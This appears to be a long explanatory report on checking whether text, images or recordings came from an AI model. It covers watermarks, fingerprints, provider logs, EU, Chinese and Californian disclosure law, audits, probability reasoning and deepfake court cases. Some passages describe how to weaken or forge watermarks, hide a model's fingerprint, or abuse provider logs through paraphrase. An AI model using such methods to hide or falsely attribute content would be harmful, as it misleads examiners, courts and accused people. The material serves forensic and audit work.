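Here x_i is one of N pictures, and K is the generator's fingerprint. If the fingerprint has a strength of 0.1 at a given pixel and the leftover content varies by 3, the fingerprint is invisible in one picture. Averaging 10,000 pictures reduces the variation to 0.03, and the fingerprint stands out. The examiner then checks how closely the leftovers of a new picture match each generator's fingerprint. Yu, Davis and Fritz showed in 2019 that even two GANs with the same design and training data can have different fingerprints if their training started from different random numbers.

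Such tests usually assume a closed set, meaning that one of the listed generators made the picture. A program that covers only DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion will assign a FLUX picture to one of these three unless it can return "none of them". To do that, it must require a minimum resemblance, and every such threshold will reject some genuine matches.

Fine-tuned copies of a model are also hard to identify. People often adapt FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion by training only the denoising network. The decoder does not change, so any traces it leaves can point to the family of models but not to the particular copy. Retraining the decoder could change these traces and hide the family as well.

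### Running the model again

Someone who has a model's weights can repeat a generation using the prompt, seed and settings a user claims to have used. If FLUX.1 produces the same image of a stop sign again, down to the cracks in the paint, coincidence is practically impossible.

Rerunning a text model on the same prompt can produce different output even with greedy decoding. Computers round the result of every calculation, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Such differences are tiny in a real model, but they can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores ranks higher, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

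Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The server had processed the requests in groups of varying size, which changed the order in which numbers were added during the model's calculations. When the researchers kept that order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

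An examiner can avoid most of this problem by having the model read the disputed text instead of generating new text. The model calculates the probability of each token given the actual tokens before it, so one small difference does not affect the rest. If the examiner also has the seed, each token should be the one the random draw selects, or a very close second. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind, Token-DiFR. Within 300 tokens, it could detect almost without error whether a provider had secretly used a less precise copy of the model.

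Without the seed, the examiner can still compare candidate models. Suppose that one model gives the tokens of a 200-token text a typical probability of 0.50 and another gives them 0.45. The text is then (0.50/0.45)²⁰⁰, or more than a billion, times as likely under the first. The comparison only ranks the models on the list, so the text may still have come from another model or a person. It also assumes that the examiner has the right prompt.

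A customer can check which model a service is running by sending the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measuring how much the two sets of answers differ. The customer shuffles the answers between the sets to see how large a difference arises by chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used such a test in 2024 on 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that the answers from 11 of them had a different distribution from those of Meta's published weights. The test can expose a substituted model, but it can't be used to judge a single file.

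Providers could also keep their outputs and search them when someone asks about a text. NIST mentions this possibility and notes that researchers have not yet studied it extensively. Sadasivan and colleagues found an easy way to abuse it. A teacher could ask the model to paraphrase a student's essay, which would put a close copy into the provider's records. A later search would flag the student's original. The attack worked every time in their experiments.

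Cryptographic proofs let a provider demonstrate that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. With each output, it can supply a proof that the committed model produces this output from this input, and anyone can check the proof without rerunning the model. The zkLLM system (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Such systems calculate with whole numbers instead of rounded decimals, which removes the rounding problem, but the proof then covers a converted version of the model.

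Neither a proof nor an exact rerun shows where a text first came from. Anyone can give a model a person's essay and tell it to repeat the essay word for word, and the model will produce that essay on every run. The proof or rerun is evidence of origin only if the prompt comes from a record the accuser could not have written, such as the provider's log from before the dispute.

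## What providers must mark and disclose, and how to check it

Providers hold most of the evidence about their models' outputs, including watermark keys, logs and training data. Several laws now require them to mark outputs, publish information or let outsiders run tests. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has changed their practice most, and people can use it to judge whether a provider is transparent.

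### Article 50

Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that offer systems for generating text, images, audio or video, to mark outputs in a form that software can read and to make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) points out that a provider can therefore comply even if nobody can identify the origin of some outputs.

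Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system in their work, to put a visible label on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), a free EU icon with the letters "AI" is enough for a picture, while audio needs a spoken notice at the start.

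The legal meaning of "deepfake" is wider than the everyday one and covers realistic images, audio and video of objects and places as well as people, if someone could mistake them for authentic. The law firm Reed Smith notes that under the European Commission's final Guidelines, even a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can count as a deepfake. A company that posted the FLUX.1 image of a red stop sign as a photograph of a real junction would probably have to label it.

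Both duties have exceptions. Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, or of changes that leave the user's input substantially the same. The Guidelines also exclude translations, source code, short outputs and data that passes only between machines. Deployers don't have to label a text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Deepfakes that are obviously artistic or satirical can carry the label where it won't spoil the work, such as in the end credits. Platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers.

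A missing label is weak evidence of a breach, because a newspaper can lawfully publish an unlabelled article written entirely by a model if an editor reviews it and takes responsibility. Some providers also mark more than they have to. For example, Claude's translations carry a watermark, although the Guidelines exempt translations.

### Dates and signatories

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate on 8 and 9 July. The Guidelines followed on 20 July.

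The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the machine-readable marking requirement. That extension has now expired, and it never covered deployers' labels. Deployers don't have to label images, audio or video that they generated before 2 August. For text, the cutoff applies to the date of publication.

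About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. A later list from the European Commission has 95 signatories for the providers' section, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX.1. Google has also signed. The Commission says enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, since signing doesn't prove compliance. Providers that haven't signed must show that their own methods are adequate. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

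### What the Code requires of providers

Signatories must mark most content with at least a signed metadata record and an imperceptible watermark. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026) believes only C2PA fits the Code's description. Providers may also keep logs or fingerprints of their outputs, but not as a substitute for the two marks. They must try to preserve marks on files that users upload, and their terms must forbid users from deliberately removing marks.

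Free-form text needs only a watermark, because it can't reliably carry metadata, and the requirement applies only above 200 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that watermarking lowers quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

A text just over the threshold may still be too short for a reliable test. Delbianco and colleagues analyse a simplified watermark in which each token scores 0 or 1, with an average of one half in unmarked text. The examiner reports a watermark if the average over n tokens is above

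1/2 + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

where α is the highest acceptable false positive rate. For 200 tokens and a rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.607. If the watermark raises the expected average by ε, and each score depends on a token and the h tokens before it, then replacing a random share δ of the tokens lowers the expected average to

1/2 + ε(1 − δ)^(h+1)

Suppose h is 4 and ε is 0.125, the value for a one-round tournament when the model always has two equally likely words. The expected average is 0.625 before editing, just above the threshold. Replacing 5% of the tokens lowers it to 0.597, so the detector will miss the watermark more often than not.

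Damaged positions provide no evidence, and they also add noise because the examiner can't tell which ones they are. In this example, the edited text has to be about 67% longer to provide as much evidence as before, whereas 29% would be enough without the noise. In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues found that ignoring this noise nearly doubled the estimate of how much editing a watermark could tolerate. Real systems use more rounds and collect more evidence per token, so the example shows how editing affects detection but doesn't predict any provider's detection rate.

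Detection rates for text watermarks vary widely with the length, type and language of the text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages and 56 to 59% of 400-token ones. On program code it was barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57 for the two models, which supports the decision to exempt source code. A provider's own detector may do better than the simple average used in these tests. OpenAI tested its text watermark in all 24 official EU languages at the same false positive rate, and detection ranged from 42.2% of texts in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. OpenAI can strengthen the signal in languages where detection is weak.

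### Open-weight models

Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as apps or websites, but not to the models inside them. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* that the Act does not exempt free and open-source systems. The Guidelines do exclude open-source components, including models, that are not complete systems. A company that builds a public image generator from the weights of FLUX.1 therefore has to mark its pictures, but a company that only publishes the weights does not appear to have this duty.

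The Code recommends building the watermark into the model, according to the law firm PLMJ. This would make the mark harder to leave out of an open-weight model. When the Code was a draft, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models. People who use a model privately are not deployers under the Act, so they don't have to label what they make.

### Can a provider add the marks afterwards?

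In March 2026, researchers argued that providers can't meet Article 50 by labelling outputs after generation. This is largely right for text, because adding a watermark to the word choices later would mean rewriting the text. The argument is weaker for images, because SynthID adds its watermark to a finished picture and the watermark still survives most ordinary edits.

The case for layered marking is that no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements, as Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*. The Code therefore asks for two marks, so that one may survive if the other is lost. This argument concerns how many marks an output needs, so it is compatible with the earlier one about when the provider adds them. For images, who controls the marking step probably matters more than either. A company that runs its model on its own servers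 can add both marks after generation without giving users a chance to interfere, but a company that gives away the weights can't.

### Who can use the detectors

Signatories must also give people a way to check for the marks, normally for free. According to DLA Piper, smaller providers may charge very heavy users a reasonable fee, but may never charge regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. Providers may restrict a text detector to verified experts, because its results are less reliable and could mislead people. This restriction is supposed to end once text detection is reliable enough.

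| Provider | Who can check files | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone, for images, audio and PDFs | Approved research, academic and similar institutions |
| Anthropic | Anyone, for Content Credentials from Claude | Eligible regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and selected businesses |
| Google | Anyone who signs in, for images, video and audio | No public tool as of September 2026 |

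A newspaper that wants to check a suspicious article can apply to use Anthropic's text detector but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI accepts only organisations that study text provenance or detection. A student whose teacher suspects them of using ChatGPT or Claude can't run either detector. Nemecek and colleagues object that people can challenge a wrong result only through the company that produced it.

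Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each one. The law firm Freshfields lists options including a standard interface that forwards each query to the right detector, a public "signpost" in the content that names the detector to use, and a shared detector for all providers.

### China and California

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text as well as other media. Providers must put a visible label on content that could mislead the public, and must record its origin in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Unlike the EU's rules, they also give social media platforms a large role. Platforms must check posts for this metadata and label a post as AI-generated if they find it. If they don't, they must still label the post as possibly or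 probably AI-generated when the uploader declares the use of AI or the platform finds other traces of it.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Lawmakers amended it in 2025 to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Providers must include a hidden disclosure with the company's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer everyone a free detector and let users add a visible label. The 2025 amendments also require large platforms to show users provenance information from 2027, and makers of new cameras to offer an option to record it from 2028.

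California's hidden disclosure gives someone checking a picture more information than the EU's minimum, which only has to record that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The Californian law does not help with checking an essay.

### Training data and the Transparency Index

Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027. The official template covers the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. California's training-data law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to describe their data sources and state whether they bought or licensed any of the data and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. Such summaries might show that a developer copied a lot of text from a particular newspaper's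 website, but not whether any one article influenced an output.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more than the law does. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions score developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. In the 2025 edition, published in December, the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and in the companies assessed. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Neither of those two appears on the Commission's list of providers that have signed the Code.

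None of these duties requires a provider to know or explain how a model computed a particular output, such as FLUX.1's red stop sign. The Code's commitments cover marking, detection, labelling, testing and documentation (Munch 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The Chinese and Californian rules cover labels, provenance and data. Another part of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions, but this right doesn't cover the activations behind an output.

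### How to check a provider

In an early audit of this kind, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible labels for deepfakes in 18%. The duties were not yet in force, so these figures are a baseline rather than a rate of violations. Later tests were narrower. Reuters tested Meta's detector on cropped pictures, and Indicator measured how platforms label posts. Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no organisation yet exists to carry out or accredit independent audits of text watermarks.

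Anyone can still run a basic check on images and audio by generating a sample through every route that customers use, such as the app, the API and any cloud service that resells the model. If 5% of a provider's pictures had no mark, a random sample of 60 would include at least one unmarked picture about 95% of the time. The test should also include some genuine photographs and recordings, to see whether the detector wrongly flags them. A few dozen can expose a detector that often makes this mistake, but they can't confirm a false positive rate as low as 0.1%.

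The examiner then tests the original files for each mark separately. For metadata, an independent C2PA checker is worth using as well as the provider's own, since checkers have given different results for the same file. The result should include the signer and whether the signature is trusted. OpenAI's checker gives a negative result for valid records issued by other companies.

The next step is to repeat the tests after ordinary handling. For a picture, this means taking a screenshot, cropping it, compressing it and uploading it to a few platforms, and for a sound recording, converting the format and cutting out a short clip. A screenshot normally loses the metadata, but if the watermark disappears too, the second layer has failed. An examiner with access to a text detector should test passages of about 200, 400 and 800 tokens in several languages, first unchanged and then with 5% and 10%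 of the words replaced.

Finally, the examiner compares the results with the provider's documents, which often explain an apparent failure. For example, OpenAI adds a text watermark to ChatGPT's output only for users in the EU, so a test from New York could find no watermark even if OpenAI is complying with the rules.

An examiner could also use the documents to ask why OpenAI and Anthropic describe only one mark for some content, when the Code normally requires two. OpenAI lists a watermark but no signed metadata for audio, and the reverse for PDFs. Anthropic describes Content Credentials for the files that Claude makes, and says that nothing else in the file changes. The companies may have a good answer, because the duty depends on what is feasible for each kind of content.

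Outsiders can't test some of the claims providers make about their marks. Anthropic states that its text watermark can't be traced to a person or organisation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could secretly give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by finding the key that matches. The text would look the same either way, so only an audit of how the company manages its keys could show whether it does this. Nemecek and colleagues also want providers to release matched samples with and without the watermark, publish its settings, and report a detector's score instead of only a yes or no.

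Delbianco and colleagues propose that a text detector should return one of three results: "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The provider would set separate limits on how often the detector wrongly attributes a text to the provider's model and how often it wrongly rules that model out. The Code already requires signatories to let users download a signed copy of a detection result. If that copy also listed the detector's version, the length of the text and the two error limits, the accused person and their accuser could refer to the same evidence.

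## Reaching a verdict on a disputed item

A newspaper may have an hour to decide whether to publish a picture, while a court may have months and can order people to hand over files. Both can make the same checks in the same order, but they need different amounts of evidence before they act.

The examiner should first write down the exact question, because the answers to "Was a model involved?" and "Did the student write it?" can both be yes for the same essay.

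### The order of checks

The examiner should first ask whoever originally posted the file for the original and keep an untouched copy, because uploading often removes a signed record and editing can weaken a watermark. On the same day, the examiner should ask any provider that may hold logs of the generation to preserve them, because it may delete them before anyone needs them.

Reading the signed record and running the watermark detectors usually takes minutes. Each detector covers only certain models, so the examiner should list which models the check covered.

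Checking a file's source and context takes longer. The examiner asks who made the file, how it reached the person who supplied it, and whether other recordings of the same event exist. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, summarises guidance that judges should listen for careful phrases such as "I received this video from another person". A witness who says this has the file but can't vouch for what it shows. Similarly, storage records can help show that nobody changed a file after it was saved, but not that the scene was real when someone recorded it.

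Passive detection comes next because its error rates are hard to apply to a single file. The provider's logs come last only because they take the longest to obtain, often through a court order.

| Check | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | A known signer vouched for this history | Very little, since most files have no record |
| Watermark | A model that the detector covers was probably involved | A slightly lower probability of AI involvement |
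| Source and context | An older copy or independent footage may settle the matter | A reason to delay publication |
| Passive detection | A reason to investigate further | Little, if someone had a motive to hide a model's involvement |
| Provider's logs | The model produced this item for a certain account at a certain time | That provider is less likely to be the source, for the period its logs cover |

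The examiner can stop when no remaining check could change the decision. For example, if a newspaper printed the same picture in 2005, no current model made it. A platform that only wants to add an "AI" label can stop once it detects a watermark, but a teacher about to accuse a student needs to check further. If every check finds nothing, the verdict is "undetermined", and a newspaper can say so or leave the picture out.

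### What one test does to the probability

Suppose a magazine wants to know whether a model was involved in an article. Its editors estimate from experience that models were involved in 10% of similar submissions. Half of all AI text comes from models whose watermark the editors can check. The detectors find 93% of marked text and have a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Of 10,000 such articles, 1,000 involve a model. About 500 of these carry a watermark, and the detectors flag 465 of them. They also flag 9 of the 9,000 human articles. The probability that a flagged article involves a model is therefore 465/474, or about 98%. Among the unflagged articles, 535 involve a model and 8,991 don't, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability only from 10% to about 5.6%.

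The general formula is

P(AI | hit) = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

where π is the probability before the test (the prior), h is the share of AI texts that the test flags, here 0.5 × 0.93 = 0.465, and f is the false positive rate. The table adds a second prior and a passive detector that catches 90% of AI text from any model, with 1% false positives.

| Test | Prior | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
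| Watermark | 10% | 98% | 5.6% |
| Watermark | 1% | 82% | 0.5% |
| Passive detector | 10% | 91% | 1.1% |
| Passive detector | 1% | 48% | 0.1% |

With a prior of 1%, a hit from the passive detector is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though the detector catches nearly twice as many AI texts as the watermark test. Its false positive rate is ten times as high, and when AI text is rare, most of the texts it examines are human. A miss from the passive detector seems to be stronger evidence that a text is human, because the detector covers every model. But this depends on its 90% detection rate, which may be far too high for a text that someone has reworded to avoid detection.

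An examiner who reports "98%" should also report the 10% prior, because the result depends heavily on it. Someone accused on the basis of a hit can reasonably ask where that prior came from.

### Results that are not independent

Odds are convenient for combining several tests. They are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Each hit multiplies the odds by h/f, which is 465 for the watermark test and 90 for the passive detector.

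If two passive detectors both flag an article, an examiner might multiply the odds by 90 twice, which raises a prior of 1% to about 99%. But both detectors may be reacting to the same thing, such as the formulaic English of someone writing in a second language. If, among texts the first detector has flagged, the second flags half of the human ones and 95% of the AI ones, its hit multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The probability is then 48% after the first hit and 63% after the second.

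Other kinds of evidence are also easy to double-count. Five websites that copied a picture from one account are a single source. A platform's "AI" label adds nothing to a signed record if the platform took the label from that record. The results of a watermark check and a passive detector are closer to independent, because false positives in the watermark check depend on a secret key and have little to do with the writer's style, which can mislead a passive detector.

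### Mixed human and AI work

Suppose the magazine's 10% consists of 4% that a model wrote and 6% that people wrote and a model translated. Both kinds can carry the watermark at full strength, so a hit raises both probabilities by the same factor. The probability that a model wrote the article rises to about 39%, and the probability that a model translated it rises to about 59%. A model was almost certainly involved, but it probably did not write the article.

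Earlier drafts and a document's version history can show who contributed what, but after several rounds of editing it may be impossible to tell. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) argue that in fact-checking, where editors and models revise the same text in turn, provenance marks degrade until nobody can cleanly separate the two contributions. They also note that platforms have no common format for marking such mixed text. The verdict will often have to be that a model was involved but its role is unknown.

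Edited photographs raise the same problem. A watermark left by using Gemini to remove a passer-by doesn't settle whether a road junction had a stop sign, but the edit is crucial if the dispute is about who was standing there. In both cases the examiner needs the original. The Canadian guidance recommends asking for the original whenever someone offers an enhanced recording, and asking whether the software only made the recording clearer or filled in missing information.

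### Forged marks

The false positive rate counts only accidental hits. If someone has forged the watermark in 1% of the human articles that reach the magazine, the detectors flag about 1.1% of human articles instead of 0.1%. The probability of AI involvement after a hit then falls from 98% to about 82% or, with a prior of 1%, from 82% to about 30%.

Forgery is probably rare in ordinary submissions, but it is a serious possibility when the author has enemies or the picture could embarrass someone powerful. A second positive result from the same detector doesn't help, because a forger would have targeted that detector. Better evidence would be a log entry from before the dispute, or a camera original that shows the same scene without the watermark. Camera signatures need similar care, because the forged Nikon pictures had genuine ones. An examiner should also check whether the certificate has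 been revoked and whether the photographer was at the scene.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

People can also use the existence of deepfakes to deny real evidence, which is known as the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, describes five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation gained support when the report was in writing, but mostly not when it was on video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

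The existence of convincing fakes is a reason to set the prior above zero. It applies equally to every recording, so nobody should count it again as evidence against a particular one. Courts have mostly reached the same view through different reasoning. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology is improving. According to the International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*, the judge also took judicial notice of how widespread it is, accepting this without requiring proof. But Lee writes that the court rejected claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated, because nothing supported them.

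Not every judge requires lawyers to support a suggestion that evidence is fake. Mitchell, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes a case in which the court let the defence question an agent about whether a video was AI-manipulated, although the lawyer could offer no basis for the theory. Mitchell points out that professional rules already forbid lawyers to raise issues without a basis in law and fact.

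A detector is little help to someone defending a real recording, because a good fake would also be expected to produce a negative result. Other footage of the event, a witness who was there and the original file are all better evidence.

### *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*

The best-known case of suspected deepfakes in court is a California housing dispute. According to Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions*, the plaintiffs asked for summary judgment in March 2025, and Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine of their exhibits.

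The suspicion began with how the videos looked and sounded. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the woman's mouth did not match her words. The judge also found the speech monotone, lacking the expected pauses, and "generally robotic".

On 11 July the court ordered the self-represented plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits and submit declarations. One of them, Maridol Mendones, tried to blame another person, Geri Haas, for a video. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) recounts that the judge then examined the metadata, which listed the camera as an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Apple's AI features arrived with iOS 18 and need an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max, so that phone could not have run them.

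This argument does not depend on the metadata being accurate. If it was accurate, Apple's AI features could not explain the video. If it was false, the plaintiffs had submitted a file with a false history.

The judge ended the case with a terminating sanction on 9 September and refused to reconsider in early November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. The plaintiffs' account of the files was central to the outcome. Visible flaws prompted the inquiry, but a better generator would not have produced them. The Canadian guidance cites this case but still warns judges against relying on visual inspection.

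Another fabrication got much further and led to an indictment. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material. The government later had the case dismissed, and the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material. The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence learned of the case from a judge's response to a survey.

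### Proposed evidence rules

To authenticate an item in a US federal court, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who knows the item is usually enough. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a draft Rule 901(c) with a stricter procedure for suspected deepfakes.

Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first offer evidence that could support that finding. The other side must then persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. A witness's word is usually not enough, because a good fake can deceive a witness. The party making the claim must also give notice before the trial unless the court decides otherwise.

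Brinsa lists eight facts that Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has suggested could support the initial claim. They include odd metadata, a missing original, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. At most two of the eight concern what someone can see or hear in the recording.

The committee is keeping the draft in reserve because it has seen few cases. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned, and it left out state courts. A Virginia judge has called family cases in those courts a hotbed for fabricated images. A majority of the judges surveyed still favoured a rule, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, however,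 has argued since 2020 that courts already have the tools they need (recent talk summarised in Starling Lab, 2026).

A separate draft, Rule 707, covers evidence openly produced by AI, such as a facial recognition match. If a party offers such evidence without an expert witness, it would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The May 2026 version goes further and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the result. The drafters are concerned that opposing parties cannot cross-examine a program.

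Rule 707 would probably also cover the output of a neural detector such as Pangram. Under the rule's draft note, courts would consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the opposing party can get access to it, and whether tests resemble the case at hand. A provider's text detector that only approved organisations can use would do poorly on access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find it unreliable, but an expert can overcome this by describing the training and presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. Under the Canadian guidance, similarly, a detector's result is only an aid and should be accompanied by expert evidence on the method and its error rates.

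Neither draft is close to becoming law. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put Rule 707 more than three years away at the earliest. The committee discussed deepfakes again on 15 October with a panel of specialists. Shira Anderson of OpenAI told it that she did not expect a scientific method of detecting AI images to emerge, and that watermarks would improve but never become completely reliable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

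### Could a model's internals serve as evidence?

Nobody used attribution graphs or features in these cases, and there is no well-known example of anyone using them to authenticate an item. An examiner who could use them would already have the model, and probably the prompt, so it would be simpler to rerun the generation to test whether the model made the item.

A graph could help in a dispute over who is responsible for a detail. Suppose an advertiser asked FLUX.1 for a white stop sign, got a red one and published it. A court wants to know whether the advertiser's wording led to the red. The log would show the prompt, and a graph from a rerun could give partial evidence of whether the model's own associations had outweighed the word "white".

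The same methods might be more useful on detectors. If an expert could show that a neural detector had flagged a photograph because of its compression rather than any trace of generation, the other side would have a specific reason to reject the result.

### What labels do to belief

Platforms and newspapers usually publish their verdicts as labels. In *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, Zolynski (2026) lists the limited ability of labels to inform people as one of the challenges for the EU's rules, and experiments support this concern.

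Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the US and the UK. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. A "false" label had three times the effect. Readers assumed a model had written the labelled headlines without human supervision. A label on a translated or lightly edited article can therefore make readers distrust accurate work. Stating what the model did would probably reduce that distrust.

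Labels can also have too little effect. Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing and warned them that it was fake. Many who believed the warning still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt. This is a reason for courts to settle a challenge to a recording's authenticity before the jury sees it.

The effect on unlabelled items is harder to notice. In 2020, Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. People were willing to share about 16% of the false headlines with a warning and 36% of those without one, compared with 30% in a group that saw no warnings. Some readers apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline. The effect disappeared when some true headlines carried a "verified" label. These warnings were about falsehood,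 so the effect may differ in size for AI labels.

A missing label is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are synthetic and the platform correctly labels 33% of them, the rate Indicator found in its first audit. That leaves 134 synthetic pictures among the 934 without a label, or about 14%. A reader who knew this should lower the probability that an unlabelled picture is synthetic from 20% to 14%.
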